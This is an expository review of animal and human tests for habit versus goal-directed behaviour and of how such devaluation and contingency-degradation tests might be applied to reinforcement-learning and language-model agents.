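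Free pellets lower the correlation because they also arrive in stretches with little pressing. The model needs a separate correlation for each food to reproduce Balleine and Dickinson's 1998 result.

The correlation determines the strength of goal-directed control, *g*. The model adds a habit strength, *h*, which grows when food follows a press and shrinks when it doesn't. The probability of pressing increases with *Ig* + *h*, where *I* is 1 if the rat values the food and 0 if it does not. Devaluation therefore removes the goal-directed part and leaves the habit. In the model, long training produces habits because the rate of pressing becomes steadier, so the rat has less chance to experience a correlation and *g* falls.

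Researchers disagree about whether experiments with fixed intervals support this theory. DeRusso and colleagues trained animals on interval schedules and found that they formed habits when the wait for the next reward was unpredictable, but not when it was always the same. Pressing faster earns little extra on either schedule, so *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* treats the result as evidence against the theory. Perez and Dickinson think the result supports it, because animals with a fixed wait pause after each reward and speed up as the next one comes due, so over short periods they still get more food when they press more. This seems a fair reply, since their model already uses short periods, but it means that an experimenter needs a record of when each animal pressed, as well as the overall schedule, to test the theory.

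### The four combinations of results

The table assumes that the experimenter has ruled out the problems above and confirmed that the animal no longer wants the devalued food.

| After devaluation | After degradation | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Acts less | Acts less | The action meets both criteria and is goal-directed. |
| Acts less | No change | The animal knows what the action produces and uses the food's current value, but has not adjusted to the free food. |
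| No change | Acts less | The animal responds to the loss of contingency, but nothing shows that the food's current value controls the action. |
| No change | No change | The action may be a habit, or goal-directed control may have failed for another reason. |

Halbout's saline rats showed the second pattern. With only one action, that pattern would be weaker evidence of knowledge, because a Pavlovian response to the chamber can also decline when the food loses value.

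If an animal passes only the degradation test, the experimenter should check whether it has eaten the food while in its new motivational state, because a goal-directed rat can fail the devaluation test if it has had no chance for incentive learning. Competition from the chamber might also have reduced the action, even if the animal had no belief about what the action causes.

Rats in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* failed both tests. Free food did not change their rate of pressing, and neither did a later aversion to the food, although the aversion made them eat less of it in the test chamber. Failing both tests is stronger evidence of habit than failing one, but both are null results.

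Behaviour can also fail to match knowledge. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, people could press a space bar for 25p rewards and, after each two-minute block, rated how far pressing caused the reward. As the title says, the mismatch appeared in people with the disorder. A rat can't give a causal rating, so an experimenter who sees it press when pressing gains it nothing cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or fails to use it.

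### Looking for positive evidence of a habit

An experimenter who calls an action a habit because devalued and non-devalued animals behaved alike is relying on a null result. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) object in *Hierarchical Action Control* that an animal could produce the same result because it is confused or forgetful, or has trouble combining what it believes with what it wants. Its behaviour would then come from a goal-directed system that is working badly.

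Turner and Balleine looked for behavior that would distinguish habit from confusion. In *Stimulus control of habits*, they trained 20 rats with two levers and two signals, each combining sound and light. One lever earned sucrose pellets during one signal, and the other lever earned the same pellets during the other signal. In the extinction test, the rats that kept pressing despite their aversion to the pellets mostly pressed the lever that matched the signal, so their pressing was far from random even though it was insensitive to the food's value.

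Turner and Balleine needed both findings because the matching alone would not prove a habit. A rat could know that the left lever produces pellets during the clicks, but if it were acting on that knowledge, it should have pressed less once it disliked pellets.

Their second experiment makes confusion an even less likely explanation. For the last three training sessions, one signal became unreliable, with reward available on only half of its presentations. Rats with the aversion pressed the matching lever less than the other rats did during the unreliable signal, but not during the reliable one. The same rats could evidently use the pellets' new value, but did so only during the unreliable signal.

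Turner and Balleine mention one remaining doubt. The rats may have been pressing because pellets relieve hunger, while the illness may have put them off only the taste. In that case the procedure would have devalued the wrong feature of the outcome.

### Other explanations for failing

Even real and repeatable insensitivity to devaluation does not show that the animal is a model-free learner. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, produced this insensitivity in a theoretical learner that chooses only by planning ahead. The learner sorts its experiences into groups, each with its own rules. It can therefore treat the devaluation and the lever as belonging to different situations, and keep pressing as if the food had not been devalued. This happens after overtraining, and the learner still refuses the food in a separate consumption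 test, so the usual check that devaluation worked would not reveal the problem.

*Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) argues that practice joins separate actions, such as pressing the lever and going to the magazine, into a sequence that the animal chooses as a whole. When it chooses the sequence, the animal no longer considers what each step produces, so it can miss changes both in the value of an outcome within the sequence and in what causes that outcome. This would explain why some animals fail both tests.

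Part of their evidence comes from 15 people who chose between two options, each of which usually led to a different slot machine but sometimes to the other one. They then chose one of the machine's two arms. After a win, people who repeated their first choice also tended to repeat their choice of arm, even if they landed on the other machine, where that arm was no more likely to be the better one. They seem to have chosen both steps at the start. A learner that only stores a score for each arm of each machine would not make this mistake. The sequence account also suggests that a habit could break into separate actions if the sequence stops working, and Dezfouli and colleagues report that overtrained animals returned to goal-directed control after extended extinction.

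Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig offered a simpler account in 2019. In their model, a habit grows stronger each time the animal repeats an action in a given situation, whether or not the action is rewarded. Reward matters only because it leads a goal-directed system to choose the action repeatedly. The habit stores no value, so devaluing the food does not change it, and free food weakens it only if the animal starts doing something else. Perez and Dickinson object that the model can explain the difference between ratio and interval schedules only by adding arbitrary assumptions.

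### Evidence from brain lesions

Balleine and Dezfouli describe some brain damage that makes animals less flexible and some that makes them more flexible. The second effect would be unexpected if habit were just goal-directed control working badly. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, the dorsomedial striatum or the mediodorsal thalamus become less sensitive to both devaluation and degradation. Disabling the dorsolateral striatum leaves even overtrained rats goal-directed, as with the head-fixed mice. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* adds that control normally shifts from the dorsomedial to the dorsolateral striatum as training continues.

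The loss of flexibility is weaker evidence than the gain, because damage could simply make it harder to remember which lever produced which food. The experiment that used free food to revive pressing helps answer this objection. Rats with a broken connection between the prelimbic cortex and the mediodorsal thalamus did poorly on the devaluation test, but a free food still revived pressing on the correct lever, so they could tell the levers and the foods apart. The gain in flexibility is harder to attribute to general damage. Balleine and Dezfouli note that habits are fast, so removing them may just give a slower goal-directed system time to act, but even then a second process must have been controlling the action before.

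Other lesions affect only one of the two tests. Halbout and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing dopamine from the dorsomedial striatum impaired sensitivity to degradation but not to devaluation. One reason may be that degradation requires an animal to revise what it has already learned. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats with a broken connection between the thalamus and the cortex passed a devaluation test after their initial training. The experimenters then swapped the foods that the two actions earned and again devalued one of the foods. Control rats favoured the action that now earned the valued food, but rats with the broken connection performed both actions about equally.

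## Applying the tests to AI agents

Experimenters have to infer what goes on inside a rat from its behavior, but they can directly read the numbers stored in a simple artificial learner. This lets them check what each test detects before trying it on a system as hard to interpret as a language model.

### Both tests on two simple learners

Suppose a learner can press a left button, which always earns outcome A, or a right button, which always earns outcome B. Each outcome is worth 1. A model-free learner stores one number, Q, for each action and corrects it after each press:

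Q(action) ← Q(action) + 0.1 × (reward − Q(action))

This is a one-step version of a standard learning rule that *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) sets out in full. With practice, both numbers approach 1, and the learner presses the two buttons equally often.

The experimenter then removes the buttons and presents A alone, with a reward of 0. The model-free learner hasn't pressed anything, so its value for each button stays the same. When the buttons return, it still presses them equally. A model-based learner stores which outcome each button produces and, separately, what each outcome is worth. It calculates 1 × 0 = 0 for left and 1 × 1 = 1 for right, so it presses right on the first trial.

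As with rats, the test works only if the learner can't learn from the worthless outcome during it. Otherwise, ten left presses that delivered A would cut the model-free value for left to about 0.35. Experimenters prevent this by testing rats in extinction, but with a program they can switch learning off.

It is harder to keep a model-free learner from passing the contingency degradation test. Suppose both outcomes are again worth 1, but one A arrives on every trial whatever the learner does, so pressing left no longer adds anything. Pressing right now brings B as well as the free A, for a reward of 2. If the model-free learner keeps learning, its value for right climbs to 1.1, then 1.19, and reaches about 1.65 after ten presses. It comes to favour right, as a goal-directed agent should, without any record that A and B are different outcomes.

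| | Model-free: left, right | Model-based: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| After training | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A devalued with the buttons removed | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| A free on every trial, after ten right presses with learning on | 1, 1.65 | 1, 2 once its model includes the free A |

Switching learning off for a final choice would be too late, because the stored values would already have changed. How quickly the agent's choices change is also an unreliable guide, since a model-based learner may need many trials to correct its model. A better control is to remove the buttons while delivering the free A's, then switch learning off and return the buttons. The model-free values would still be equal, but the model-based learner would press right, as long as its model predicts that the free A's will continue.

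### The successor representation

Another kind of learner passes the devaluation test without planning ahead. It stores a successor representation, a table of the expected number of visits to each later state from a given starting state, and it stores each state's reward separately. To value a starting state, it multiplies the expected visits to each later state by that state's reward and adds up the results.

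Carvalho and colleagues explain how to detect this learner, using an experiment that Ida Momennejad and colleagues ran on people in 2017. One path went through states 1, 3 and 5 and ended with $10, and the other went through states 2, 4 and 6 and ended with $1. Participants then relearned only the second half of each path. For some, the two rewards were swapped, while for others the rewards stayed in the same states but state 3 now led to state 6 and state 4 to state 5. Both changes made state 2 the better starting point.

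After the rewards swap, a learner with a successor representation chooses correctly. Its table still predicts that state 1 leads to state 5, and it has learned that state 5 is now worth $1. After the paths swap, it chooses wrongly. It has seen what now follows states 3 and 4 but has not been back to state 1, so its table still predicts that state 1 leads to state 5 and its $10. A model-based learner chooses correctly in both cases, and a model-free learner chooses wrongly in both. The participants adjusted to both changes but did better after the rewards swapped, which suggests that people use a mix of methods.

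Ordinary outcome devaluation changes only an outcome's value, so it cannot distinguish an agent that plans from one that uses a successor representation, a stored table of predictions about which states will follow. The second agent's pass still counts by Dickinson and Balleine's standard, because it does represent what its action leads to, but its table can go out of date. Contingency degradation, as experimenters run it on rats, might not reveal this either, since the rat experiences the new contingency with the lever available, and a successor learner could also correct its table under those conditions. To tell the two agents apart, the experimenter has to change a later step while keeping the agent away from the first choice.

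### Tests of adaptation in reinforcement learning

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, built a test for artificial agents that closely resembles devaluation. They drew on neuroscience experiments for detecting model-based behaviour in people and animals. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation.

The agent moves around an environment with two end points, T1 and T2. At first T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 a reward of 2, so from most places the agent should head for T1. The experimenters then cut T1's reward to 1 and start the agent close to T1, behind a one-way passage, so that it encounters the new reward but not the rest of the environment. They then start it midway between the two end points. An agent with a good model and good planning should go to T2 immediately. The LoCA regret adds up how often the agent fails to reach T2 during further training, so a perfect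 score is 0.

In a small grid, a model-based learner that replanned fully at every step scored 0, even when the experimenters made it learn ten times more slowly. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, scored 39.52 (in thousands of training steps). The experimenters also tested MuZero, which plans with a learned model and had set records on Atari games, on a task in which a weak car has to climb a hill. Its best score was 2.24, against 7.30 for a model-free method, so it adapted faster but far from perfectly.

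The score combines how well an agent adapts at first with how quickly it relearns, so an agent that fails at first and then relearns quickly gets a fairly low regret. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) object that nearly any learner can relearn once it has the whole environment to explore. Their version gives a yes-or-no result. While the agent is still training only near T1, they periodically freeze its learning and test it from starting points throughout the environment. This is much closer to an extinction test. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two well-known model-based agents, adapted poorly.

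Wan and colleagues also showed why a model-based learner can fail. They compared three simple ones that did about equally well before the change, and only one adapted. One of the two that failed updated the value only of the state it was in, so what it learned at T1 did not change its values for the rest of the grid. The other predicted two steps ahead but assumed it would keep behaving as it had in training. Both then mostly wandered back and forth and got no reward, while a model-free learner kept going to T1 and collecting its reward of 1, so a ranking by reward alone would have placed the model-free learner above them. Later studies, including *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) and *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), used LoCA to test modified versions of PlaNet and Dreamer.

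Contingency degradation has been used less often, but *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2022) simulated it with an agent made of two neural networks. Training pushes one network to stay simple, and the other overrides it when the simple response would be wrong. The agent adapted more slowly to degradation after longer training, as rats do. The simulation was meant to explain findings about brains and behaviour, not to test whether an AI system is goal-directed.

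### Proposed marks of goal-directedness

By 2020, people writing about AI safety had connected the psychologists' distinction with their own debates about goal-directed AI. One program might play noughts and crosses by searching ahead, and another by looking up each move in a table. The two may play identical games, but only the search resembles model-based control. The table resembles a habit if the program filled it in by learning from past games, but not if a programmer filled it in at random, because a habit at least suited the situation in which the animal learned it. This comparison helps clarify what "goal-directed" means, but it did not include a proposed test.

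The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents because their training is sensitive to the effects of their outputs, while systems trained only to match correct answers are not agents. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he argued that a system can meet a more demanding standard, acting for reasons, if it uses a model of its environment to search forward through possible actions.

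Butlin's condition concerns how a system chooses its actions, so behaviour on a devaluation test does not settle whether the system meets it. An agent that uses a successor representation can pass such a test without any forward search, while MuZero does search forward but still fell short on LoCA, which tests how well an agent adapts to a local change in its environment.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, list devaluation among the tests used on people but measure something else, namely how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. Their score is

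GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

If random stacking gave a tower 14 cm high, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model built one of 17 cm, the score would be 3/4. The experimenters estimated abilities from subtasks, such as judging a block's height from several noisy measurements. Most of the models they tested in early 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

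A system acting entirely from habit could score 1 on this measure, since the goal never loses its value. Everitt and colleagues raise a related problem with using the number of measurements a model takes as a sign of persistence. They note that a language model can get stuck repeating its last output, so the count cannot distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour.

### A devaluation design for language-model agents

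*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) gives a detailed plan for running the test on a language-model agent, though Schulz and Scheuber have not run the experiment. They wanted to know whether such an agent could help explain compulsive behaviour. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep responding for outcomes they have been told are worthless. This may be because their knowledge of what their actions bring is weak, or because their habits are too strong.

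The design starts with identical copies of one agent, which earn rewards for responding to cues. One copy trains briefly and another trains at length. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The agent gets no feedback during the test, as in an extinction test. The experimenter also checks whether the agent knows which outcome each response earns.

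Another copy of the model gets a written account of the training history instead of the training itself. If it behaves like the trained copies, reading about the training was enough to produce the result. If it behaves differently, the model might just be too weak to use any written description, so the experimenter must also show that it can use one on some other task.

The last step is to silence the pathway inside the network that links the cue directly to the response. The two explanations predict different results:

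| | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores devaluation | After brief and long training alike | Only after long training |
| Knows which response earns which outcome | Poorly | Well |
| After silencing the pathway | Still ignores devaluation | Becomes sensitive to it |

Schulz and Scheuber give the most weight to silencing part of the agent, because the text it receives stays the same and so cannot explain a change in behavior. But this test requires an agent whose habitual and goal-directed parts the experimenter can separate. Moskovitz and colleagues designed their agent with such parts. When they disabled its more flexible network, it ignored the signal for its current destination and always went to the one it had visited most. Experimenters cannot assume that a language model has parts that are this easy to separate.

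### What is hard about language models

A stated devaluation may test only whether the agent follows instructions. An agent that reads "outcome A is now worthless" and stops pressing left may be doing what it would do if it read "stop pressing left". Silent devaluation avoids this problem, but the agent may not learn that the outcome has lost its value. A rat can learn that pellets are now disgusting by eating one. Reward training changes a language model by making some of its outputs more likely, so receiving a worthless outcome without having done anything may teach it nothing. It might then keep responding for the same reason as the full rats that had never eaten pellets while full, which had not learned that the pellets were now worth less to them. The experimenter would need to check separately that the devaluation had worked, for example by offering the agent a direct choice between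 the two outcomes.

A language model can learn from its input text, including the record of its own actions and their results, even when its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are frozen. The experimenter therefore has to keep the outcomes out of that record as well as freeze the weights.

A model might also produce the expected pattern by imitating its training text, which includes accounts of habits and of how people behave in experiments like these. Schulz and Scheuber suggest asking language models from other developers to forecast the result beforehand. They tried this on a published study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4's scores could therefore reflect either an anxiety-like state or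 a good guess at what comes next.

It may also be unclear what the outcome is. Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of checks. The agent might represent the outcome as passing the checks, finishing the job or pleasing the user, and an experimenter who devalues the wrong one will see no change in the agent's behavior.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue from this kind of ambiguity that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse running towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and observers can always describe the goal more finely. In their view, a measurement shows only how well some formal description fits the system. They are also sceptical of looking for goals inside the system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and a classifier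 given the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned.

The argument is strongest against methods that pick the goal that best fits the behaviour from a list of possible goals. Devaluation tests only whether behaviour changes when a particular outcome loses its value, and experimenters can repeat it with other descriptions of the outcome. For example, they could put the mouse off one kind of cheese and see whether it still runs to another. They would not learn everything the mouse wants, but the result would not depend on which description they preferred. The experiment on weights is weaker evidence, since different sets of weights can perform the same task, and most researchers who look for goals inside a network examine its activity while it runs.

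*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines that kind of internal evidence with behaviour. An agent that fails to reach a goal may have the wrong objective, misunderstand its situation or be unable to work out the steps, and these failures can produce the same behaviour. The researchers therefore first tested whether a language-model agent could find its way around simple grids. They then altered the grids without changing their difficulty, and added objects that resembled possible goals. Finally, they trained small classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity to see whether the network carried information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned. In a devaluation test, probes could show whether an agent that keeps responding still carries the information that the outcome has changed. However, a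 probe can find information that the agent never uses, so the experimenter would still need an intervention like Schulz and Scheuber's silencing.

### The nearest experiment so far

No one appears to have published an outcome devaluation or contingency degradation test on a language-model agent. Schulz and Scheuber mention a related result, in which GPT-3 showed signs of model-based planning in a text-based choice task. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) came closest to a devaluation test in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, where they changed an agent's task but kept everything else it saw the same.

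One experiment replaced the task with "xxxx" partway through and told the agent that it could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol kept acting in 81.3% of responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in a simulated science laboratory and 94.6% in an online shop. In the household, it did so in 99.7% of responses when its situation suggested an obvious next step, but in only 28.9% when it still had a choice to make. This looks like a response triggered by a stimulus. But a missing task does not make the old outcome worthless, and an agent holding a book beside a shelf might reasonably guess what the user wanted.

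Their other experiment is more like devaluation after overtraining. They trained models on recorded examples of completed tasks and tested them at intervals. In each test, they substituted a new task that made the recorded next action wrong, then counted how often the model performed that action anyway. In most settings, this happened more often as training went on. One model had been trained on examples that began by restating the task. It correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

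That model had evidently processed the new task, so its mistake was not simply a failure to register it. But these models had learned by copying examples, so their actions had never produced a reward that could be devalued. Liu and colleagues trained one model by reward instead, and it too came to repeat the old action more often. Repetition may also have increased with training simply because an untrained model is worse at the task in general and so matches the recorded action less often. Against this explanation, Liu and colleagues found that models became more sensitive to the task when training penalized any drop in how much their predictions depended on it. For one model, the penalty also raised average success on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%.
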